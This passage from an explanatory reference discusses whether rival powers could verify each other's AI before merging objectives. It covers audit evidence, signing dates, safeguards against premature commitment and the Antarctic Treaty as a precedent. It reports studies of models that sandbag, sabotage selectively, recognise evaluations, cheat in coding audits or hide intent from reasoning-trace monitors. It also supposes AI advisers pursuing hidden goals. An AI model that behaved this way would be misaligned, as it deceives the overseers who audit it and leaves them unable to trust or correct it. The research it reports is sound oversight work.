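An audit can also prevent a merger by wrongly flagging a trustworthy system. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors make this mistake when they look for sandbagging, which means performing badly on purpose to hide an ability. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that had odd but harmless habits. Another team had to tell them apart.

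After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and flagging all three benign models. When they could also train the models, they classified two correctly. If they had used the first audit to decide which models' owners to merge with, they would have rejected all three with benign models and accepted one with a sandbagger. Five models are too few to give a reliable error rate, but the experiment shows that suspicious-looking behaviour can be poor evidence.

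Some of the training restored the hidden abilities of both sandbaggers, but it also improved some of the benign models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore found it easier to remove sandbagging than to detect it. Removal might be enough for a joint successor, since neither side needs to know who caused a fault once it is gone. But removal doesn't help a party decide whether to trust a rival's existing AI.

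### What a rival would be able to check

The auditors in most of these experiments had working copies of the models, and many could look inside them. A rival may get much less access. It would also have to confirm that the system it tested was the one the other side used.

Competitors can cooperate to some extent. Anthropic and OpenAI have run alignment evaluations on each other's leading public models and published the results. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's findings helped it learn about its own models' limitations. But a power preparing to break an agreement would be more likely to use a system it had never released.

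Sharing the most advanced systems would expose their secrets. Miller and colleagues suggest that AIs could submit their code to a program that would reveal their utility functions and nothing else. Both sides would have to trust the program, so they would probably have to build it together. This would be a smaller project than building a joint successor, but would depend on the same unsolved problem of reading values from a network.

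#### Systems that know they are being tested

An audit may also be misleading if the AI can tell it is being audited. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can recognise an evaluation and behave differently during one. A developer could also train an AI to do this. For an auditing experiment, Anthropic created models that sabotage work when its own staff use them but generally not when others do. Conversely, a rival could build an AI that behaves well only for inspectors.

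Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, studied how easily automated coding audits can be distinguished from real use. Giving the auditor instructions, tools and code from real deployments raised a measure of realism from 4.6% to 32.8%. It didn't significantly change how often the models cheated, so the unrealistic audits hadn't obviously understated the problem. Still, rivals would probably be reluctant to share these materials, especially if they came from military or unreleased systems.

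Reasoning traces, the text that many models write while working through a problem, might reveal a plan to deceive. Taylor and colleagues, who include a researcher at Anthropic, think current models may be unlikely to evade basic monitoring when they sandbag, but they also point to growing awareness that such monitoring is fragile. In their experiment, the models were trained directly to underperform and didn't have to reason about it, so their traces contained no sign of sandbagging. A rival might set out to fool its inspectors, and Taylor and colleagues consider it realistic to assume that such a developer's models could sandbag this way, though they think the assumption is probably too pessimistic for today's systems.

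#### How much to rely on an audit

The audit results are discouraging for an all-at-once merger. Three of the four teams found the planted behaviour, which is close to the 76% accuracy the worked example requires when a traitor could take everything, and the AI auditors did much worse. The comparison is only rough, because finding a planted behaviour isn't the same as catching a traitor.

Smaller stages would help. A 58% detection rate would be enough if a traitor could gain at most 10 extra units between checks. At a 22% detection rate, the limit would be about 4.6 units. Both figures depend on honest parties always passing, which the sandbagging experiment gives reason to doubt.

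All of this evidence concerns AI systems, so it doesn't show whether a government has described its own aims honestly. Rivals might judge that from its laws, past conduct and spending, but those are weak evidence of what it would do if it controlled the future.

### Systems that accept human correction

Parties that can't verify an AI's values well have good reason to keep the power to correct it. But that power can obstruct a merger, as Dai warned in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*.

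Suppose a company can correct its own AI, while a rival AI answers to nobody. The rival would refuse to merge if the merged system accepted the company's corrections, because the company could then rewrite the agreed weights. But without the ability to make corrections, the company would lose its protection against mistakes in the system's design. Two AIs that answer to different people have a similar problem, because each side would want to stop the other from changing the merged objective.

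Human control also makes an AI's values less informative. An inspection might show what the AI currently pursues, but its owners could later change that. The rival would then have to judge what the owners want, which is harder to verify than either AI's values. A successor that nobody can alter doesn't have this problem.

Dai thought the ability to coordinate was probably an important part of an AI's competitiveness, so safety methods meant to keep AIs competitive would have to preserve it. If AIs outside human control can merge and those under human control can't, developers may feel pressure to give up control to keep up. Dai raised this as a general concern and wasn't sure whether others agreed.

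The parties could keep some control by requiring both sides' consent to any correction, as they might for a shutdown. This works only if people on both sides still control their AI, so it wouldn't help a developer whose rival had already lost control of its own.

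## When to sign

Two powers that can't yet check each other's AI could wait until they can. Auditing and enforcement will probably improve, and each side will have more time to work out what it wants. But both sides will also learn who is winning, and the one ahead will hold out for better terms.

### Ignorance against reliability

The following example is this reference's own illustration. It takes the surpluses from the US–China model when the favourite's chance of winning is 50%, 90% and 99%, and treats them as the surpluses at an early, a middle and a late signing date. The chances that an agreement signed on each date would hold are invented, and rise as verification and enforcement improve. The expected gain is the surplus multiplied by the chance that the agreement holds.

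| Date | Surplus, as a share of all resources | Chance the agreement holds | Expected gain | Expected gain if failure costs half of all resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 98% | 20% | 20% | −20% |
| Middle | 60% | 60% | 36% | 16% |
| Late | 9% | 90% | 8% | 3% |

The middle date is best, but the early one would overtake it if an early agreement had a 37% chance of holding instead of 20%. Each extra percentage point of reliability adds almost a full point to the gain from signing early, but less than a tenth of a point to the gain from signing late. So the example supports working on enforcement now at least as much as it supports delay.

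The fourth column is based on the assumption that a failed deal returns both countries, without loss, to the gamble they would have faced anyway. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* argues that an attractive enough deal can be worth making even if it might collapse, especially if the parties can recover what they staked. Recovery is plausible after a broken promise to share, but much less so once a country has handed its weapons to a joint system.

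Larger losses from a failed agreement favor signing later. If failure means losing more than about a quarter of all resources, signing early is worse than never signing. The middle date is still best with these numbers, but only because an agreement signed then is fairly likely to hold. If that agreement had a 40% chance of holding, the middle date would still be best when failure caused no loss, with a gain of 24%. But if failure meant losing 40% of all resources, the middle date would gain almost nothing and the late date about 4%.

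Multiplying the surplus by a probability also overstates the value of unreliable agreements, because a risk-averse party values a one-in-five chance of safety at less than a fifth of the value of certain safety. With the model's logarithmic utility and an even split of the surplus, certainty equivalents rise by about 2% for the early date, 18% for the middle date and 6% for the late date. The middle date is still the best, but the early date is now the worst.

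However, the example allows only one attempt. If an early deal failed harmlessly and left time for another, the countries could try early and again at the middle date, for a total expected gain of about 48%. They may not get that chance, because a deal is most likely to break when one side has clearly pulled ahead.

The three dates could also fall very close together. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". A government that waits for the middle date may have only a few weeks before the last one, too little time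 to negotiate anything.

### Committing too soon

The surplus measures gains by what each party wants when it signs. If a party has misjudged what it wants, a deal with a large surplus may be worth little to it.

In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people knew little about shares and were struggling with hyperinflation, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* uses this case to show how people may give away claims on the future before they understand them. Claims on galaxies carry this risk because nobody today has much idea what a government could do with one.

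Moral mistakes may be harder to notice. Two great powers that merged their objectives in 1925 would have done so before decolonisation and before most of the world accepted universal human rights. Even if their leaders had described their values honestly, a system that faithfully pursued those values would have kept pursuing them permanently. There is no obvious reason to think the leaders of the 2020s have finished correcting such errors.

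The governments would also need advice from AI systems to write the objective, and they couldn't fully check that advice. If an adviser had goals of its own, drafting a permanent objective would be its best opportunity to advance them. If both governments used advisers trained in similar ways, the advisers might recommend the same bad clause, and each government would take the other adviser's agreement as confirmation.

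A merger is more exposed to these risks than a division of resources. A country that has secured half the universe can later change its mind about how to use it, but one that has put its values into a joint successor can do so only if the design allows for correction. Forethought's paper suggests that early deals might settle only who owns what and leave open how it is used. A full merger can't leave that open, because its purpose is to decide how everything is used.

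In the worked example, a party gets 50 from an equal merger and expects 34 from arming. If an error in the objective would make its half worthless, it should refuse to merge when the chance of error is above 32%. A cautious government might well put the chance higher, given how little anyone knows about writing such objectives.

This threshold is too favourable to arming because it leaves out the similar risk that arming carries. The winner of a race also has to give its AI an objective, probably in more of a hurry and with no rival checking the work. The winner's mistakes and values would then govern everything. Someone unsure which values are right therefore has a reason to prefer a deal that preserves both sides' values. That uncertainty favours dividing resources over merging, though, because two separate societies can compare their results.

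### Bad luck and bad reasoning

Almost every early deal will disappoint somebody. In the worked example, if the side that turns out to be stronger keeps an equal merger, it gets 50 when it could have netted 64 by arming. It may wish it had never signed, but its reasoning was sound, because the deal insured it against turning out to be the weaker side.

Unlike the disappointed winner, a party that finds it gave up half the future because it couldn't imagine wanting more made a mistake regardless of who won the race. One test is whether the party would sign again knowing only what it could have known on the day, as the disappointed winner would.

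Changes of values don't clearly belong to either group. A country might reason as well as anyone could in 2026 and still reject its conclusions after a century of reflection, in a way it could not have foreseen. An agreement that allows only for mistakes would hold that country to values it no longer has, but allowing for every change of mind would mean the agreement bound nobody.

### What each safeguard costs

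Forethought's paper proposes several safeguards, mainly for deals between individuals, and some of them don't work for governments. For example, a court could require people to show that they understand a contract before they sign it, but nobody is in a position to set such a test for a government.

#### Committing only part

One proposal would stop any individual from staking more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. Two powers could limit themselves in the same way by agreeing to put a fixed fraction of whatever each ends up controlling into a common pool and divide it equally. The table applies this to the US–China model at even odds, and to evenly matched parties in the worked example.

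| Fraction committed | Each country's certainty equivalent | Arms bought by each party in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 25 |
| 10% | 2,180 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 4,330 | 12.5 |
| All | 5,000 | 0 |

Even a small commitment provides a lot of insurance. With 10% committed, the loser ends up with about 500 units instead of 1, which removes most of the danger for a country with logarithmic utility. But the parties still compete for the other 90%, so they buy nearly as many arms as before. A cap therefore suits parties that worry more about losing everything than about an arms race.

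#### Grounds for voiding

Courts can release people from contracts they signed under duress or by mistake, or whose terms are grossly unfair, though poor judgement alone isn't enough. Forethought's paper suggests wider grounds for voiding early deals. The parties could agree that a future AI model will void their deal if it concludes the deal was badly conceived.

The party that turns out stronger would have a strong incentive to blame faulty reasoning for what was only bad luck. If adjudicators wrongly released it one time in four, and an arms race followed, each side would still expect 46 at signing, which is better than 34. But each would also have some reason to prepare for the race, and both would have to trust the adjudicating model, which is as hard to audit as any other model.

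The parties could reduce the temptation by having the clause release a party from the merged objective but not from its agreed share. A country that had misdescribed its values could then use its half differently, but one that merely regretted sharing would gain nothing by claiming a mistake. The parties would lose whatever the merger would have gained by putting all resources to their best use. The clause also works only while somebody can carry it out, so the parties would have to build it into any joint successor from the start.

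#### Expiry and staged renegotiation

Alternatively, the parties could sign for a limited time, so that a mistake would not be permanent. Forethought's paper describes an initial deal that covers only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate again towards the end of that period.

But the parties can still compete for whatever arrives after the deal expires, so they have as much reason to arm as if they had committed only what arrives before then. For AI powers that would be a small share, since most of the universe lies more than 20 years away. If 95% of the prize in the worked example arrives after expiry and strength will decide who gets it, evenly matched parties each spend 23.75 on arms, nearly as much as with no deal. They would also have 20 years to arm, and both would know when the deal ends.

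The parties can avoid most of this if the existing terms continue until both agree to change them. A party that has become stronger then has no better claim at the review, unless it is willing to break the agreement. But either side can also veto corrections, so a side that benefits from an error can keep it in place.

### What happened in Antarctica

Forethought's paper cites the Antarctic Treaty as a precedent for reviewing a deal in stages. According to the paper, the treaty provided for a review after 30 years partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctic resources would be, and this may have made agreement possible.

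The text of *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) supports a narrower lesson, since it has no expiry date. From June 1991, 30 years after the treaty entered into force, any state with a vote under it could request a review conference, and if none did, the terms continued. *U.S. Involvement in Antarctica and the Origin of the Minerals Convention*, a chapter of a 1989 study by the US Office of Technology Assessment, says the 1991 date probably mattered less than some people had suggested. It also gives a plainer reason why the treaty left out minerals, which is that there was no pressing need to deal with them in 1959 and the negotiators knew how hard a fuller agreement would be.

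Leaving the Antarctic Treaty takes at least four years. If a review conference approves a change and the voting states haven't all ratified it within two years, any party can give notice, which takes effect two years later. That is ample warning in Antarctica, but a race between AI rivals might be over sooner.

The treaty also contains a rule that works much like basing weights on a past date. Seven countries had claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. The treaty neither recognises these claims nor cancels them, but nothing a country does while the treaty is in force, such as building a new base, can strengthen its claim.

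It can still win influence. A country that joins the Antarctic Treaty later gets a vote only while it does substantial research in Antarctica, for example by running a station. *America on the Ice* (Klotz, 1990) gives dates showing that one country earned a vote this way before 1981 and 12 did from 1981 to 1989. The approaching review might explain some of the increase, but the same countries were also watching negotiations over mining, so the dates alone can't separate the two causes. Klotz's advice is more direct evidence. He urged American officials to choose the number and location of stations based on both science and how much say the United States would have in preserving the treaty or shaping its replacement.

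The negotiations over mining in Antarctica followed the logic of early merger quite closely. The treaty's voting members believed they were much more likely to agree before anyone made a major discovery. Their first attempt, a convention that would have regulated mining, never came into force. In 1991 they signed the Madrid Protocol, which bans mining. The United States, a strong party, made its signature conditional on an exit. It refused to accept a ban that nobody could ever change, according to Daily Maverick's *Antarctic diplomatic spat spurs renewed push for unambiguous mining ban* (2024), and obtained a possible way out after 2048.

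From 2048, countries will be able to request a review of the Antarctic Treaty's protocol. ASOC's *The Antarctic Treaty* (2024) notes that many people wrongly believe the treaty itself expires then. *Antarctica*, a study of strategic competition there, explains that changing the protocol would take a majority that includes three quarters of the countries that already had a vote by a fixed past date. So nobody can prepare for the review by recruiting new voters.

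Countries may be preparing in other ways. Carnegie Moscow Center described each country as trying to expand its influence in Antarctica, and thought the ban unlikely to survive the review unchanged. Lowy Institute's *Antarctica's treaty testing times* reports that China plans a station about 17 kilometres from one that Russia intends to reopen, in a region that American expeditions explored and mapped. Stations also do scientific work, and Russia wants its station for monitoring satellites, so this evidence only suggests that countries are positioning themselves decades before the review.

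Antarctica is a favourable case, because no country could have used the continent to overpower the rest. Even so, it suggests that AI rivals should plan a review that leaves existing terms in force, instead of setting an expiry date, and that nothing they build before the review should count in it.

### Fixing the weights now and merging later

The parties need to agree on weights before they know their relative power, but they need more knowledge to merge safely. They could therefore sign a contract now that fixes the weights, keep their AI systems separate, and merge only after passing agreed verification tests. The argument that follows is this reference's own.

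In the timing example, the countries would fix their terms on the early date, when the surplus is 98%, and merge on the late date, when a merger has a 90% chance of holding. If the promise were certain to survive until then, the expected gain would be 88%. Fixing terms and merging on the middle date gains 36%, so the two-step plan is better if the promise has at least a 41% chance of surviving. This again assumes that failure leaves the countries no worse off, which is more reasonable here because neither side hands over anything until the tests are met.

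If the contract fixed only the weight given to each party's values, a party could change its values before the merger to get more out of its weight. It would be safer to promise shares of resources now and convert them into weights at the merger. Each side would also have had years by then to reflect on its values, which removes part of the case against signing early.

The tests could measure whether each side's inspectors find flaws that the other has deliberately hidden in practice systems. The pass mark should depend on how much a party could gain by betraying the other, so it could be lower if the parties planned to hand over their resources in small stages. A joint team would have to build the practice systems, because a party that wanted to delay could otherwise hide flaws that nobody would find.

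Delay is the main weakness of the plan. A party that is pulling ahead can formally keep its promise while making sure the tests never succeed, by limiting access or disputing the results. A party that is falling behind is tempted to accept poor tests so that the merger happens while it still matters. The contract could reduce both problems by setting a date after which each side takes its agreed share, whether or not they have merged, and by treating a refusal to allow inspection as a breach.

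#### Whether the promise would survive

Signing doesn't change what the stronger side can get by arming. Until the merger happens, that side also hasn't given up anything that would make it harder to leave.

The stronger side would probably demand new terms instead of abandoning the agreement. In the worked example, the two sides might settle on 80 and 20 and then merge peacefully. The promise would have failed as insurance, but the parties would still have avoided a war. If both sides expected this from the start, each would arm so that it could be the one making the demand.

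How long the promise lasts without enforcement depends on how much the leader still fears losing. In the US–China model, a country that has promised half of everything prefers to keep its word until its chance of winning passes about 92%. In the worked example, where the parties are indifferent to risk, a party would want to leave once it was about 77% sure of having the four-to-one advantage. A smaller promise lasts longer. If only 10% of resources were committed to the common pool, a country with logarithmic utility would keep its word until it was about 99% sure of winning.

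Enforcement could extend these limits, but it would have to work from the day of signing, when it is least developed. It could be weaker than in a full merger, because a party that breaks the promise gets only what it could win by arming, while a traitor inside a merger might take everything. That is true only if the other side can still respond, which it may be unable to do if it relied on the promise and let its own laboratories lapse.

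If a race is going to produce a winner, one side's odds of winning will pass 92% at some point, perhaps quickly. The parties would therefore have to pass the tests and complete most of the handover before then. If verification improves more slowly than one side's lead grows, the leader will no longer want the promised merger by the time it is due to happen.
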